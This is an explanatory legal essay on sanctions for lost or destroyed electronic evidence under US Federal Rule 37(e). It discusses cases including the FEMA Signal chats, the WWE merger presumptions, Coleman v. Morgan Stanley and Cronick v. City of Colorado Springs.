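Judges had already developed the duty to preserve evidence before Rule 37(e), and the rule does not apply to anything a party deleted before that duty began. The duty has clearly begun by the time a company receives a formal complaint, but it often begins earlier, once litigation is reasonably foreseeable. In *Rule 37(e)*, Joseph (2015) gives the example of a supermarket that had to keep its video of a shopper's fall because, ten days after the fall, it knew the shopper had hired a lawyer to claim for the injuries.

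The meaning of "reasonably foreseeable" is open to argument. A large retailer can be sure that some customer will sue it this year, but if that were enough to trigger the duty, it would have to keep every recording from every store. The duty makes sense only if it depends on a particular dispute. Once organisations foresee such a dispute, they usually issue a litigation hold, an instruction to the relevant employees to stop deleting material and to the IT department to suspend automatic deletion.

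Other laws may require a party to keep records for reasons unconnected with the lawsuit, as when an airline has to keep maintenance logs for its regulator. According to the drafters' note, breaking such a law does not in itself show that the party had a duty to the person now suing it. Joseph thinks the breach can still matter in two ways. If the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff, a judge may conclude that a suit by such a person was foreseeable. And if the party knew of the requirement and normally obeyed it, a sudden exception suggests that the party had a reason for breaking the law that time.

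Some motions fail at this first condition. Law360's *Magistrate Won't Sanction Google For Destroying Files* (2025) describes a suit over Google's real-time bidding, the automated auctions for advertising space on web pages. The plaintiffs sought sanctions because Google had not kept certain files unencrypted. The judge refused because the plaintiffs had not shown that Google had a duty to preserve and produce the files in that form.

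### Reasonable steps

The test for reasonable steps is objective, so it depends on what the party did to preserve the information, not on what it was thinking. Joseph points out that a judge considers intent only if those efforts fell short.

The drafters did not expect perfect preservation, and told judges to consider the party's resources, its experience of litigation and whether the cost of preservation was proportionate to the case. A party is not normally responsible when a flood ruins its servers, but a judge may ask whether it knew of the risk and guarded against it.

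Computers also delete information without anyone deciding that they should, as *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f) (now 37(e))* points out. Absent exceptional circumstances, the 2006 version of the rule protected parties from sanctions when the routine, good-faith operation of a system had destroyed the information. The 2015 rule has no such exemption, so a party that leaves routine deletion running after the duty to preserve begins has to explain why that was reasonable.

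The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (2023) that Google had not taken reasonable steps to preserve its internal chats. Google's chat system typically deleted messages after 24 hours. Google did not suspend the deletion when the litigation began, and let employees choose which chats to keep. Such an arrangement is weak even if most employees are honest, because the people with the most damaging messages decide whether to save them.

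The supermarket in Joseph's example argued that this is not a perfect world and that employees do not always follow policies. The judge called the argument a "cavalier disregard" of the store's duties and ordered an adverse-inference instruction.

### Information that exists elsewhere

An email usually exists in the sender's account, the recipient's account and perhaps a backup, so deleting one copy may not deprive the opponent of any evidence. Joseph cites a 2015 appeals decision that found no spoliation where only the backups of some emergency-call recordings were lost and other copies remained. Even if every copy is lost, a party may be able to restore the original from a damaged disk or replace it with an equivalent, such as a phone company's record of the same calls. The drafters wanted these efforts to be proportionate, so a judge should not order an expensive recovery for a marginal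 memo.

This condition also helps people who try to destroy evidence and fail. Suppose a manager deletes every email about a defective product, but the plaintiff gets copies from a supplier. Rule 37(e) does not apply, because the information is not lost. A prosecutor could still charge an attempt under section 1512(c). Joseph notes that the civil judge has other powers, for example if the company gave a false answer to a discovery request, but that these presumably do not include the rule's severest measures. If the manager had tried to shred the only paper copies and failed, this limit would not apply, and the judge could treat the attempt as a sign that the company knew its case was weak. Treating emails more leniently than paper here seems hard to justify.

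### Proving that something existed

A party that complains of lost evidence must show that the evidence existed. In *Armory* the empty socket proved there had been a jewel. With electronic information, the proof may come from someone else in the conversation, from a system log, or from testimony that a device always makes a recording. It may also come from a gap in the documents a party receives. The plaintiffs in the Google Play case learned about the automatic deletion after asking why the documents they received contained so few chats.

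The opponent must show that the missing information existed and would have been relevant, but does not have to reproduce it, which would usually be impossible. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered a case in which it was unclear whether the information had ever existed.

Police in Yonkers, New York, arrested Richard Hoffer in November 2016. Hoffer sued several officers for excessive force and testified that they tased him twice while he lay face down and other officers kicked and punched him. Officer Trevor Goff agreed that he had used the taser twice, but said Hoffer was on his feet and struggling the first time. A video of that first use might have settled the disagreement. Goff testified that each use of the taser produces a video, but that the first one "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend testified that at the police station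 she saw another officer, Elyssa Tellone, holding a USB drive and heard her tell Goff, "It shows everything that we did and nothing that he did."

The trial judge refused to give an adverse-inference instruction. He was not convinced that the video had ever existed, because the taser's log showed only one use during the arrest, lasting eight seconds. Perhaps the first use had not triggered a recording, or both had happened within those eight seconds. Goff did not seem to know how the department stored its videos, so it was unclear what he meant by "overwritten". The judge also thought officers who were covering up the first use were unlikely to have testified about it. He let Hoffer's lawyer argue about the missing video in her closing speech. The jurors at first could not agree about two of the officers, but eventually found for all the officers.

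The appeals court upheld the refusal. It added that even if the video had existed, the judge was entitled to find too little evidence of intent and to discount the girlfriend's testimony. That reasoning is easier to defend than the doubt about whether there was a video. Goff had said that every use produces one, and a recording has to exist before anything can overwrite it. The log also showed one use when both sides remembered two, which is a reason to question the log. Hoffer could not resolve these questions himself because the police ran the system.

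A motion in *WP Engine v. Automattic* seems likely to fail for lack of proof, though it began with more promising evidence. WP Engine, which hosts websites built with WordPress software, accuses Automattic and its chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, of a campaign to interfere with its business. In April 2026, according to Law360's *WPEngine, Inc. v. Automattic Inc. et al*, a magistrate judge said that WP Engine "plausibly contends" that Mullenweg deleted relevant documents, or allowed their deletion, after his duty to preserve them had begun.

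WP Engine asked for sanctions in July. Daily Journal's *WP Engine accuses WordPress creator of destroying key evidence* reports the company's allegation that the defendants had deleted WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram messages over two years. WP Engine wanted the judge to give the jury an adverse-inference instruction and to bar Mullenweg, the WordPress creator, from testifying about what the messages said. It also had a post on X in which Mullenweg referred to "Signal with disappearing messages". *Automattic Fires Back At WP Engine's Motion For Sanctions* (Montti, 2026) reports Automattic's reply that Mullenweg's personal communications were with romantic partners.

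At a hearing in October, the judge said he was leaning toward denying the motion. *Judge Says He's Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine's Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026) reports that he called the post "admittedly problematic" but could not see enough to find that anyone had destroyed evidence. This was not a ruling, and no report of a final decision had appeared by early December 2026. The events of April and October are consistent, because a plausible allegation can justify further inquiry without proving that evidence was lost. For example, a person may use disappearing messages for years without ever discussing the subject of the lawsuit in them.

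### Prejudice

The harm to the opponent is hard to measure because nobody can read the missing information. Rule 37(e) does not assign the burden of proving or disproving that harm to either side, and judges can decide how to assess it in each case. Requiring the opponent to prove exactly what the missing information said would reward thorough destruction, as it would in a criminal case. But if judges presumed serious harm every time, a party could be penalized heavily for losing something trivial. A judge can avoid both results by asking the opponent for a plausible account of how the information would have helped, given the evidence that survives.

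Joseph writes that courts tend to regard a loss as more harmful when the item was central to the case, such as the product in a suit over a defect. Joseph adds that courts are readier to infer that evidence would have damaged a party's case if that party destroyed it deliberately or during the lawsuit.

Before 2015, every federal appeals court required prejudice before a judge could give an adverse-inference instruction. Under the current rule, a judge who finds intent to deprive does not have to find prejudice separately. The drafters reasoned that a party who destroys information to keep it from an opponent probably expected the information to help that opponent. Without a finding of intent, the judge can still repair the harm but cannot use the most severe measures.

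### From negligence to intent to deprive

For many years, some courts did not require intent. In *Residential Funding Corp. v. DeGeorge Financial Corp.* (2002), one side had failed to produce emails from its backup tapes in time for the trial. The Second Circuit held that a party seeking an adverse inference had to show that the other side had a "culpable state of mind", but that negligence met that requirement. It reasoned that each party should bear the risk of its own carelessness.

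According to Joseph, the appeals courts for the First, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also accepted negligence in at least some circumstances, and the one for the District of Columbia did in at least one. Other circuits required bad faith. A national company could not know where it would next be sued, so it had reason to follow the strictest rule everywhere and pay to store far more than it needed.

The 2015 amendment set one standard for electronic information. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017) quotes the chair of the drafting subcommittee, who said the amendment aimed to promote reasonable steps to preserve information, cure prejudice and deter intentional failures to preserve. The drafters rejected *Residential Funding* by name, reasoning that even gross negligence does not logically suggest that the lost information was unfavorable. Allman (2020) opens with a quotation calling the new standard "the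 biggest change" the amendments made for electronic information.

Intent to deprive requires more than an intent to delete. Allman (2024) calls it a "specific intent", which means that the person must have deleted the information in order to keep another party from using it. An employee who clears old emails only to free up storage does not have this intent, even if she knows that a lawsuit is coming.

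The Second Circuit still referred to the old standard in some decisions after 2015. In *Hoffer*, it ended the confusion and adopted the same position as most other appeals courts. It also held that a preponderance of the evidence is enough to prove intent, although several trial judges had required clear and convincing evidence because the measures are so severe. The appeals court reasoned that preponderance is the usual civil standard and that specific intent is already hard to prove, often only by circumstantial evidence. Too strict a standard would also undermine the purpose of deterring and punishing spoliation.

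The judge may decide intent or leave it to the jury. Joseph thought the jury should usually decide, once the judge was satisfied that a reasonable jury could find intent. The Fifth Circuit took a similar view in a 2023 case about physical evidence. But jurors who hear days of testimony about deleted messages may hold the deletion against a party even if they conclude it was accidental, which is a reason for judges to decide intent themselves.

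Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows the severe measures on a showing of recklessness, which means being aware of a serious risk and ignoring it. This standard comes from the version of Rule 37(e) used by its Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes between shareholders and directors. Bloomberg Government's *McMahon, WWE Leaders' Signal Use in UFC Deal Probed by Investors* quotes the investors' lawyer relying on it: "We don't have to show intentionality". An executive who receives a litigation hold, knows that an app is deleting messages and does nothing may therefore face a presumption in Delaware, even if a federal judge could not find that the executive wanted to deprive anyone of the messages.

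Canadian courts are closer to the federal standard. In *McDougall v. Black & Decker Canada Inc.* (2008), a suit over a house fire, the Alberta Court of Appeal held that the presumption arises only if a party intentionally destroyed relevant evidence when litigation was under way or contemplated, and it is reasonable to infer that the party did so to affect the litigation. Judges can still use other remedies when evidence is lost through carelessness. Unlike the federal rule, the Canadian test is the same for physical and electronic evidence.

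### How courts infer intent

People seldom admit that they deleted something to keep it from an opponent. In *Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group* (2024), the Ninth Circuit listed three things a judge may consider instead: when the party destroyed the evidence, whether it took active steps to do so, and whether it kept other material selectively. Alyssa Jones had sued her former employer and deleted text messages with co-workers while keeping others from around the same time. Selective deletion is strong evidence of intent because a broken phone or a full disk loses messages regardless of what they say. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her case.

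The timing was especially suggestive in *FTC v. Noland* (2021), in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, accused James Noland and others of running an illegal scheme. The FTC had demanded financial records from Noland's bank, which accidentally told him. Sidley's *FTC v. Noland* records that he learned of the demand on May 15, 2019, and invited associates to download Signal, an encrypted messaging app, the next day. The defendants all deleted the app in August 2020, just before they were due to hand over their phones for copying. Specialists for both sides could not recover any of the messages. The judge inferred that the defendants intended to deprive the FTC of them. One person might delete an app for an innocent reason, but several people are much less likely to do so at the same time.

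A change to an auto-delete setting can be more revealing than the setting itself, because someone may have chosen the original timer long before the dispute. In a case over the sale of the wrestling company WWE, a Delaware court found that executives had cut their Signal timers to hours or less after receiving litigation holds.

Judges also consider the party's explanation. eDiscoveryLaw's *Court Orders Two Permissive Adverse Inferences at Trial* describes a defendant that blamed the loss of its text messages on people who did not understand their obligations, but had also revealed that the same people had agreed not to write to each other electronically about the legal claims. The court took this as a sign of "a shared intent to keep incriminating facts out of evidence". That inference can go too far, since lawyers often advise clients to be careful about what they write, and not sending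 a message is different from losing one. Here the agreement mattered because it made the claim of ignorance harder to believe.

A false explanation suggests guilt but does not prove it, since people may also lie because they are embarrassed about being careless. Suspicious timing can also have an innocent cause, because a court deadline makes people handle phones and accounts they would otherwise have left alone, and they sometimes break things.

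### The FEMA Signal chats

Judge Susan Illston of the federal district court in northern California weighed most of these circumstances in September 2026. Unions, public-interest groups and local governments had challenged the Trump administration's cuts at the disaster-response agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Raw Story's *Trump suffers lawsuit defeat after judge slams staffing plan* (2026) reports that Illston found that FEMA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), had pushed the agency to plan to cut its staff from about 23,000 to 11,500.

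Karen Evans, then the acting head of FEMA, created a Signal group called "FEMA 2.0" and set its messages to disappear after four weeks. She invited Joseph Guy, the DHS deputy chief of staff, and Kara Voorhies, an adviser on FEMA. Burris quotes Illston's account of the group at length in *Trump officials caught 'intentionally destroying' evidence during court battle*.

On March 3, 2026, Illston heard argument about FEMA's refusal to renew the contracts of some of its disaster staff. According to her *Order re* expedited discovery (2026), she was concerned that the record contained too few facts, and the government's lawyer gave an account "markedly different" from Evans's sworn statement. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie's Goon Deliberately Destroyed Evidence* reports that Evans cut the timer from four weeks to one on March 11, a day after staff were reminded to preserve their messages. By then,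 Illston had ordered discovery from FEMA's leaders, and Evans was herself a defendant in the case. Evans did not back up her messages until April 25, long after the most relevant ones were gone.

Law & Crime's *DOJ lawyers were 'willfully blind' to or 'knowingly' hid 'extensive' discovery violations* quotes a June filing in which the plaintiffs said the government accepted that officials had a duty to preserve the messages. The government argued that the loss mattered little and was at most grossly negligent. The plaintiffs could prove that the chats had existed because Voorhies had handed over considerable material showing that Evans and Guy used Signal.

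Illston found that Evans had acted with intent to deprive the plaintiffs of the chats, and that her conduct went "beyond gross negligence". Illston based this on all the circumstantial evidence, including that officials kept using auto-delete after the court had ordered them to produce FEMA communications. Evans's background also counted against her, because she had once been the DHS chief information officer, in charge of its policies on preserving records. Her own lawyer had told the court that she knew more about Signal than anybody else there.

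Guy's conduct looked at least as bad, but Illston thought the evidence of intent was insufficient, so it fell outside Rule 37(e)(2). He had at least 26 FEMA-related Signal chats on his personal phone and was under a court order to search it for relevant messages. He missed a deadline for filing a statement about preserving his records, and the next day he reinstalled Signal, which wiped the messages. His lawyers said this was an accident, and he said he had thought someone else was preserving the material. Illston wrote that this explanation "makes little sense". Raw Story's *Explosive court finding as more misconduct revelations exposed for Kristi Noem's aides* (2026) adds that she called the timing "highly suspect" and found it implausible that he did not realize the phone still held relevant messages.

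The difference may lie in what each of them did. People reinstall apps for ordinary reasons and may not realize they will lose their old messages. Shortening a timer does little except make messages disappear sooner, and Evans did it a day after the reminder. It is still a fine distinction, because Guy wiped his messages while under a direct order to look for them, and another judge might well have inferred intent from that.

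CP24's *Judge rules Trump administration order to fire FEMA staffers was illegal* (2026) reports that Illston will presume in later proceedings that the lost messages were unfavorable to the government. The plaintiffs had more than that presumption to rely on. In a separate ruling the same day, Illston gave them judgment on part of their case, and the surviving evidence included a December planning document that described Evans's request for a strategy to cut the workforce by half.

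### Physical evidence

Rule 37(e) covers only electronic information. When a party loses a car, a machine or a paper file, federal judges rely on their inherent power to control the cases before them, and appeals courts still differ on the state of mind required. In the Second Circuit, negligence can be enough for an adverse inference, because *Hoffer* left *Residential Funding* in place for non-electronic evidence. If a New York company carelessly loses both a signed paper contract and the emails about it, the judge may tell the jury to hold the missing contract against the company, but not the missing emails.

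Judges may dismiss a case without finding bad faith if the loss of evidence is serious enough. In *Silvestri v. General Motors Corp.* (2001), the plaintiff blamed a defect in a car for his injuries but failed to preserve the car, perhaps only through negligence, so General Motors could not examine it. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his suit because the company could not properly defend itself without the car. But under Rule 37(e)(2), a judge cannot dismiss a case over lost electronic data without finding intent to deprive the other party of its use in the case, however badly the loss damaged the defence.

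One argument for treating physical and electronic evidence differently is that an important object is usually unique and easy to recognize and keep, whereas a company's computers produce and delete huge amounts of data every day. The argument is weaker for paper files, which can be as numerous as emails and may be printed copies of them.

### When a deletion counts as the company's

Rule 37(e) applies to the failures of "a party", but a company can act only through people, and other firms often store its data. Courts generally ask whether the party had control over the person or the information. According to Joseph, a company with a contractual right to get its data from a supplier has enough control to be responsible for preserving it. Courts have therefore sanctioned a party whose data was deleted because it stopped paying the firm that stored it.

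Restructuring a company does not necessarily remove its responsibility for preserving evidence. After investors sued the telecommunications company NTL, it went through bankruptcy and split in two. One successor kept the liability for the lawsuit, while the other took the business and the documents, then lost many of the electronic files in a computer upgrade. The court drew an adverse inference against the successor that kept the liability, partly because an agreement between the two companies gave it access to the files. Control over evidence can also come from a family relationship. One court sanctioned a woman and her business colleagues after her husband destroyed a hard drive, because they had done nothing to protect the data and the court did not believe he had acted alone.

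It is harder to decide whether an employer controls its employees' personal accounts. In the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI, the company argued that it had no control over its employees' messages on X because California law bars employers from requesting access to workers' social media accounts. According to SDNY Blog, the judge nevertheless ordered production of some of the messages. The ruling was about producing messages rather than losing them, but control matters in both cases. Evans also used her own phone, and Illston's presumption still applies against the government.

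Carelessness is easier to attribute to a company than intent is. If the IT department forgets to suspend automatic deletion, the company has failed to take reasonable steps, whoever was at fault. Intent depends on why a particular person acted. In *First Financial Security, Inc. v. Freedom Equity Group* (2016), a dispute over sales contractors who had left one firm for another, the court found that the defendant's "agents acted with the intent to deprive" the other side of deleted text messages, as Exterro's *FRCP & E-Discovery* reports. Treating the agents' intent as the company's is fair if they deleted the messages to help the company. It is less clearly fair if an employee deletes messages to hide a fraud from the employer, because the company may be a victim and have wanted to keep them.

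## What courts do about lost evidence

After finding that a party lost evidence it should have kept, a judge has to decide how the trial will deal with the gap. Suppose a staircase collapses under a tenant, who sues the landlord in an American federal court. The tenant has to prove that the landlord knew the stairs were unsafe, but the landlord's manager has deleted the emails about repairs. The table lists the measures the judge could take, from mildest to most severe, and the part of Rule 37(e) each must satisfy. Part (e)(1) requires prejudice to the tenant, and part (e)(2) requires intent to deprive the tenant of the emails.

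| Measure | What it changes in the trial | Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Nothing in the trial itself. The landlord repays what the tenant spent on pursuing the emails. | (e)(1) |
| Letting the jury hear about the loss | The tenant's lawyer can question the manager about the deletion and discuss it in the closing speech. | (e)(1) |
| Excluding evidence | The landlord cannot use a particular item, such as the manager's testimony about what the emails said. | (e)(1), unless the exclusion removes a central claim or defence |
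| Instruction that jurors may infer | Jurors are free to conclude from the loss that the emails would have hurt the landlord. | (e)(2) |
| Instruction that jurors must infer | Jurors have to assume that the emails would have hurt the landlord, and weigh that with the other evidence. | (e)(2) |
| Presumed facts | The judge takes a specific fact as true, such as the landlord's knowledge of the danger, unless the landlord answers it. | (e)(2) |
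| Shifted burden of proof | The landlord has to prove that it did not know, and loses the point if the evidence is even. | Not listed, but probably (e)(2) |
| Raised standard of proof | The landlord has to prove its ignorance by clear and convincing evidence. | Not listed, but probably (e)(2) |
| Judgment without trial | The tenant wins the case, or the landlord loses a particular defence. | (e)(2) |

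Federal judges have awarded costs under Rule 37(e)(1), although Rule 37(e) does not list them. Such an award compensates for wasted effort but does not strengthen the tenant's proof.

Letting jurors hear about lost evidence can be a useful remedy when there is little evidence of fault. K&L Gates' *Dalcour v. City of Lakewood* (2012) summarizes a case in which police lost a Taser's records, apparently through a computer error or perhaps negligence. The Tenth Circuit appeals court upheld the trial judge's refusal to allow an adverse inference, but recognized that letting the plaintiffs question witnesses about the missing records was itself a lesser sanction.

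Under Rule 37(e)(1), a judge may tell jurors to consider the loss along with all the other evidence, but may not tell them they may infer that the information was unfavorable. The distinction is a fine one, and jurors who have just watched a manager explain why he deleted his emails may well draw that inference anyway.

The drafters also limited what evidence a judge can exclude under (e)(1). A judge may bar the manager from testifying that the emails described the stairs as sound, because the tenant can't check that claim. But the judge can't exclude the landlord's entire defence, since that would amount to judgment for the tenant without a finding of intent.

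Presumptions vary in strength. In a federal civil case, a presumption ordinarily requires the landlord only to produce some contrary evidence, and the tenant still has to persuade the jury. If the judge shifts the burden of proof, the landlord has to persuade the jury instead. A judge can also treat a fact as established, and then the landlord cannot dispute it.

Shifting the burden changes the result only when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Raising the standard of proof as well has a much larger effect. Courts do not put numbers on these standards, but suppose clear and convincing evidence means at least 75% sure. If the judge shifts only the burden, the tenant wins on this issue when jurors think it at least 50% likely that the landlord knew. If the landlord must also meet the higher standard, the tenant wins even when jurors think it only 26% likely, because they are only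 74% sure that the landlord did not know.

A court can enter judgment without trial on only part of a case. In *Felman Production, Inc. v. Industrial Risk Insurers*, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, insurers asked the judge to dismiss all of a company's claims. The judge dismissed only the claim for business-interruption losses and allowed the insurers an adverse-inference instruction.

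### The WWE merger

J. Travis Laster, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, combined three of these measures in a dispute over the sale of the wrestling company WWE. He presumed certain facts, shifted the burden of disproving them to the defendants and raised the standard of proof (Laster, 2026, *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation*).

Vince McMahon controlled WWE through his voting shares. In 2022 its board began to investigate allegations that he had paid a former employee $3 million to cover up a sexual relationship, and in July he retired as chairman and chief executive. In January 2023 he used his votes to remove three directors and put himself back on the board, and WWE began looking for a buyer. In April it agreed to merge with the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts business. UFC's owner was Endeavor, whose chief executive, Ari Emanuel,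 had been McMahon's friend for more than 20 years.

Liberty Media had proposed buying WWE for $95 to $100 a share in cash, and the investment firm KKR had proposed $90 to $97.50. WWE negotiated only with Endeavor, on terms that valued WWE at $95.66 a share, all in stock. Endeavor also offered to make McMahon executive chairman of the combined company until his death, resignation or incapacity. In a voicemail in September 2022, Emanuel had told him that Endeavor would indemnify him (cover his legal liabilities) in connection with federal investigations. Shareholders sued in November 2023, claiming that McMahon had steered the sale to Endeavor for his own benefit.

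WWE's lawyers sent McMahon and other executives litigation holds in June 2022 and January 2023, but the executives still used Signal with messages set to disappear. Federal agents had seized McMahon's phone and tablet. When the government returned them in 2025, his lawyers could recover the dates of changes to the deletion timers but none of the messages. On August 5, 2022, the day the Justice Department asked WWE for information about McMahon's alleged misconduct, WWE's president, Nick Khan, set his Signal chat with McMahon to delete messages after one hour. Khan changed the timer again on January 3, 2023, the day McMahon called Emanuel three times. During the sale process, Khan also answered one of McMahon's ordinary text messages with "Langis", which is "Signal" backwards. He later testified that he had no idea why he wrote it.

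The defendants replied that the merged company and Endeavor had produced more than 37,000 documents, so losing a few messages did little harm. Laster answered that nobody could know how many messages the chats had contained, and that people who delete selectively probably delete the most sensitive ones. McMahon also argued that he had no reason to hide his dealings with Emanuel on Signal, because the two had met openly and left each other voicemails. Laster thought the voicemails made candid Signal messages more likely. That argument would be weak on its own, since almost any open conversation could be treated as a sign of a secret one. The dates the executives changed the timers are better evidence.

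Laster presumed five facts:

- Emanuel's promise of a continuing role influenced McMahon's decisions about the merger.
- Emanuel's offer of indemnification and help with the investigations also influenced them.
- McMahon decided to pursue a deal with Endeavor in 2022, before WWE began its formal review of its options.
- Khan was in touch with Emanuel between August and December 2022 to help bring about a deal.
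- McMahon and Khan worked with Raine, a bank advising WWE, to steer the sale toward Endeavor and away from other bidders.

The defendants could still use witnesses and documents to disprove these facts, but only by clear and convincing evidence. Laster reasoned that the people who had created the uncertainty should bear its consequences. The higher standard also made up for the shareholders' lost chance to confront witnesses with their own messages. He did not go as far as an earlier Delaware ruling, under which a party who had destroyed evidence could not win any important factual dispute on his word alone.

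POST Wrestling's *Vince McMahon and Nick Khan sanctioned by judge in WWE merger lawsuit* identifies two more presumptions that the shareholders had requested. One was that McMahon's role at the merged company gave him a benefit that other shareholders did not share in proportion to their stock. The other was that Khan knew in 2022 about McMahon's negotiations with Endeavor. Laster refused both without giving a reason, probably because the shareholders did not need the lost messages to prove either one. The terms of McMahon's new job were in the merger documents, and whether they amounted to an unequal benefit is partly a legal question. The surviving record also placed Khan at a lunch in August 2022 where McMahon and Emanuel discussed a deal.

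Defendants who had not used Signal objected that the presumptions were unfair to them. Laster replied that all five facts concerned McMahon and Khan, and that a court would have to judge each director's liability separately.

Laster also refused to postpone the ruling until after the trial. The defendants wanted him to see the executives testify before deciding whether they had acted intentionally. He found that the executives had been reckless "at a minimum", which was enough in Delaware, and both sides needed to know the burden of proof to prepare for trial.

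The trial was due to start on June 8 but never took place. On June 5, a lawyer for the shareholders said it was no longer on the court's calendar (Bloomberg Government, *WWE Merger Trial Taken Off Calendar, Sparing McMahon for Now*, 2026). The shareholders' lawyers say the parties settled on the last business day before the trial (BLB&G, *Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann and Block & Leviton Secure $147.5 Million*, 2026). A dispute between WWE and McMahon delayed the settlement in August. Mutter's *Judge Approves Settlement Deal To End WWE Shareholder Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Laster has approved it and that WWE was expected to pay $105 million and McMahon $42.5 million.

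The shareholders had sought between $446 million and $949 million (Gibbons, 2026, *$147.5 Million Settlement Approved In WWE Shareholder Lawsuit Over TKO Merger*), so the $147.5 million settlement gave them about 16% to 33% of what they asked for. The ruling on the lost messages came ten days before the settlement and must have strengthened their position. It is hard to say by how much, because the executives also faced testifying in public, and other embarrassing messages had already come out. Because the case settled, nobody found out whether McMahon and Khan could have rebutted the presumptions.

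Fans suing WWE in a separate case over its move to an ESPN streaming service cited the sanctions when they opposed a pause in discovery. WWE's lawyers had assured the judge in the fans' case there was no reason to expect anyone to destroy evidence.

### Coleman v. Morgan Stanley

If a party's misconduct continues, a court may turn presumptions that the party could rebut into facts that it cannot dispute. In 1998 a company owned by the investor Ronald Perelman sold its stake in Coleman, a maker of camping gear, to the appliance company Sunbeam. Perelman's company took much of the price in Sunbeam stock, which collapsed when Sunbeam's accounts turned out to be false. It sued Sunbeam's investment bank, Morgan Stanley, in a Florida state court for helping with the fraud.

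The case depended on what Morgan Stanley's bankers had known, so their emails mattered. The bank had been overwriting old emails that securities regulations required it to keep. In 2004 it agreed to a court order to search its backup tapes. It then certified that it had complied, even though employees had found more than a thousand tapes that it had not searched.

On March 1, 2005, Judge Elizabeth Maass imposed the first sanctions for the destroyed emails and the breach of her order (K&L Gates, *Judge Maass Grants Adverse Inference Instruction in Coleman v. Morgan Stanley*). She allowed an adverse inference and shifted the burden of proof, so Morgan Stanley had to prove it did not know about Sunbeam's fraud. The sanctions were severe but proportionate to the loss, because the missing emails were the natural place to look for evidence of what the bankers knew, and the bank could still defend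 itself.

More failures then emerged. K&L Gates' *Morgan Stanley's Failure to Produce Documents Found Offensive* (2005) quotes Maass's finding that the bank "desperately wanted to hide" a Securities and Exchange Commission inquiry into how it kept its emails. She concluded that the harm to Perelman's company "cannot be cured" and barred one of the bank's lawyers from practicing before her.

On March 23 she entered a partial default judgment, so Morgan Stanley lost part of the case without a trial. Jurors would have to treat many of the complaint's allegations as established, including that the bank had taken part in a "massive fraud" and helped to conceal it, according to Mondaq's *Florida Court Imposes Severe Sanctions Upon Party for Discovery Abuses*. That left them to decide mainly whether Perelman's company had relied on the fraud and how much it had lost.

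*The Dangers of Electronic Discovery* (Bielema and Carey, 2005) reports that the jury awarded $604.3 million in compensation and $850 million in punitive damages. In 2007 a Florida appeals court threw out the award and ordered judgment for Morgan Stanley because Perelman's company had not proved what the Sunbeam stock was worth on the day of the sale, as the law required for calculating its loss. The court did not base its decision on the sanctions.

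Even these harsh sanctions relieved the company of proving only part of its case. The bank's missing emails might have shown what its bankers knew and did, but the company could have valued the stock using financial records and expert testimony. Maass still required the company to prove its loss, and the appeals court ruled that it had failed to do so.

### Cronick v. City of Colorado Springs

In a lawsuit over an arrest at a motel, a judge gave the jury a presumption about a matter that should have had little bearing on the verdict. In December 2018, Sasha Cronick called 911 because a man at her motel had overdosed, and she relayed instructions that helped a neighbor revive him. She filmed the incident. A police officer, Christopher Pryor, began questioning her and told her to leave the area when she refused to give her room number. Cronick said she was backing away when he grabbed her shoulder.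 Pryor said he touched her elbow because he thought she was disobeying. She screamed at him, and he and another officer arrested her. A municipal judge later acquitted her of failing to disperse, and she sued the officers for unlawful arrest.

After the arrest, Cronick began livestreaming other people's encounters with the police. The officers asked for those videos, her messages and comments about her own arrest, and records of her income from the videos. She had deleted most of this material. She said that only her husband could get into the account, but he said the opposite.

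In *Cronick v. Pryor* (Arguello, 2024), a magistrate judge, who handled matters before trial, proposed telling the jury to make four adverse inferences. The trial judge agreed that Cronick had willfully disobeyed a discovery order. She did not apply the conditions in Rule 37(e) because the sanctions came under Rule 37(b), which deals with disobeyed orders. She still held that an adverse inference requires bad faith. She put off settling the wording until she had heard the evidence at trial, so that she could "narrowly tailor" the inference.

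At the trial she gave the jury the magistrate judge's wording almost unchanged. Jurors were to presume that:

1. Cronick regularly recorded the police, and the recordings showed her disrupting their work.
2. She made money from the recordings.
3. She had deliberately deleted video of the arrest to keep it from the officers.
4. She had deliberately deleted comments and messages about the arrest for the same reason.

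By then the officers had found some of the deleted videos. Their lawyer played more than 20 clips in which Cronick insulted police officers and security guards, threatened to sue and asked viewers for money. None of the clips showed her arrest at the motel. The jury took less than an hour and a half to find for the officers.

In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit ordered a new trial in *Cronick v. City of Colorado Springs* (Phillips, 2026). It held that both the clips and the first presumption invited propensity reasoning, which means concluding that a person did something because they have done similar things before. American rules of evidence forbid this. The presumption was especially harmful because "disruptive to police business" closely resembled obstructing an officer, one of the offences the officers could use to justify the arrest. In effect, the judge told jurors that Cronick habitually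 did what the officers said she had done at the motel.

The officers argued that the instruction only gave background. Phillips answered that courts exclude character evidence because it persuades jurors too much, so its relevance is no defence. The trial had lasted less than three days and the evidence was close, so the court had "grave doubt" that the errors were harmless. It upheld a fine of $18,680.25 against Cronick and her lawyers because the deleted material also included her statements about the arrest.

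### Matching the presumption to the loss

The judge should have kept the videos of Cronick's other encounters from the jury even if she had preserved them all, so the presumption gave the officers more than the videos could properly have given them. The deleted messages about the motel, however, included a conversation about what Cronick had done before the arrest, which was central to the officers' defence. The judge could have told jurors to presume that this conversation contradicted her account. That presumption would have seriously damaged her case, but it would have concerned the question the jury had to answer.

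Courts should presume a fact only if the lost evidence could plausibly and properly have proved it. *Armory* meets this test because the presumption covered only the quality of the missing stones. The test excludes facts on other subjects, such as a party's general dishonesty, and facts that other evidence already disproves.

When a copy of the missing evidence turns up, a court can fit the remedy to it exactly, because it can read the contents instead of guessing at them. K&L Gates' *Adverse Inference and Other Sanctions Warranted* (2008) describes how a company, Metrokane, failed to produce damaging emails that its opponent later got from someone else. The court thought the opponent had exaggerated the harm. For the motions then before it, the court held Metrokane to what one email said about whether the retailer Kohl's was indemnified.

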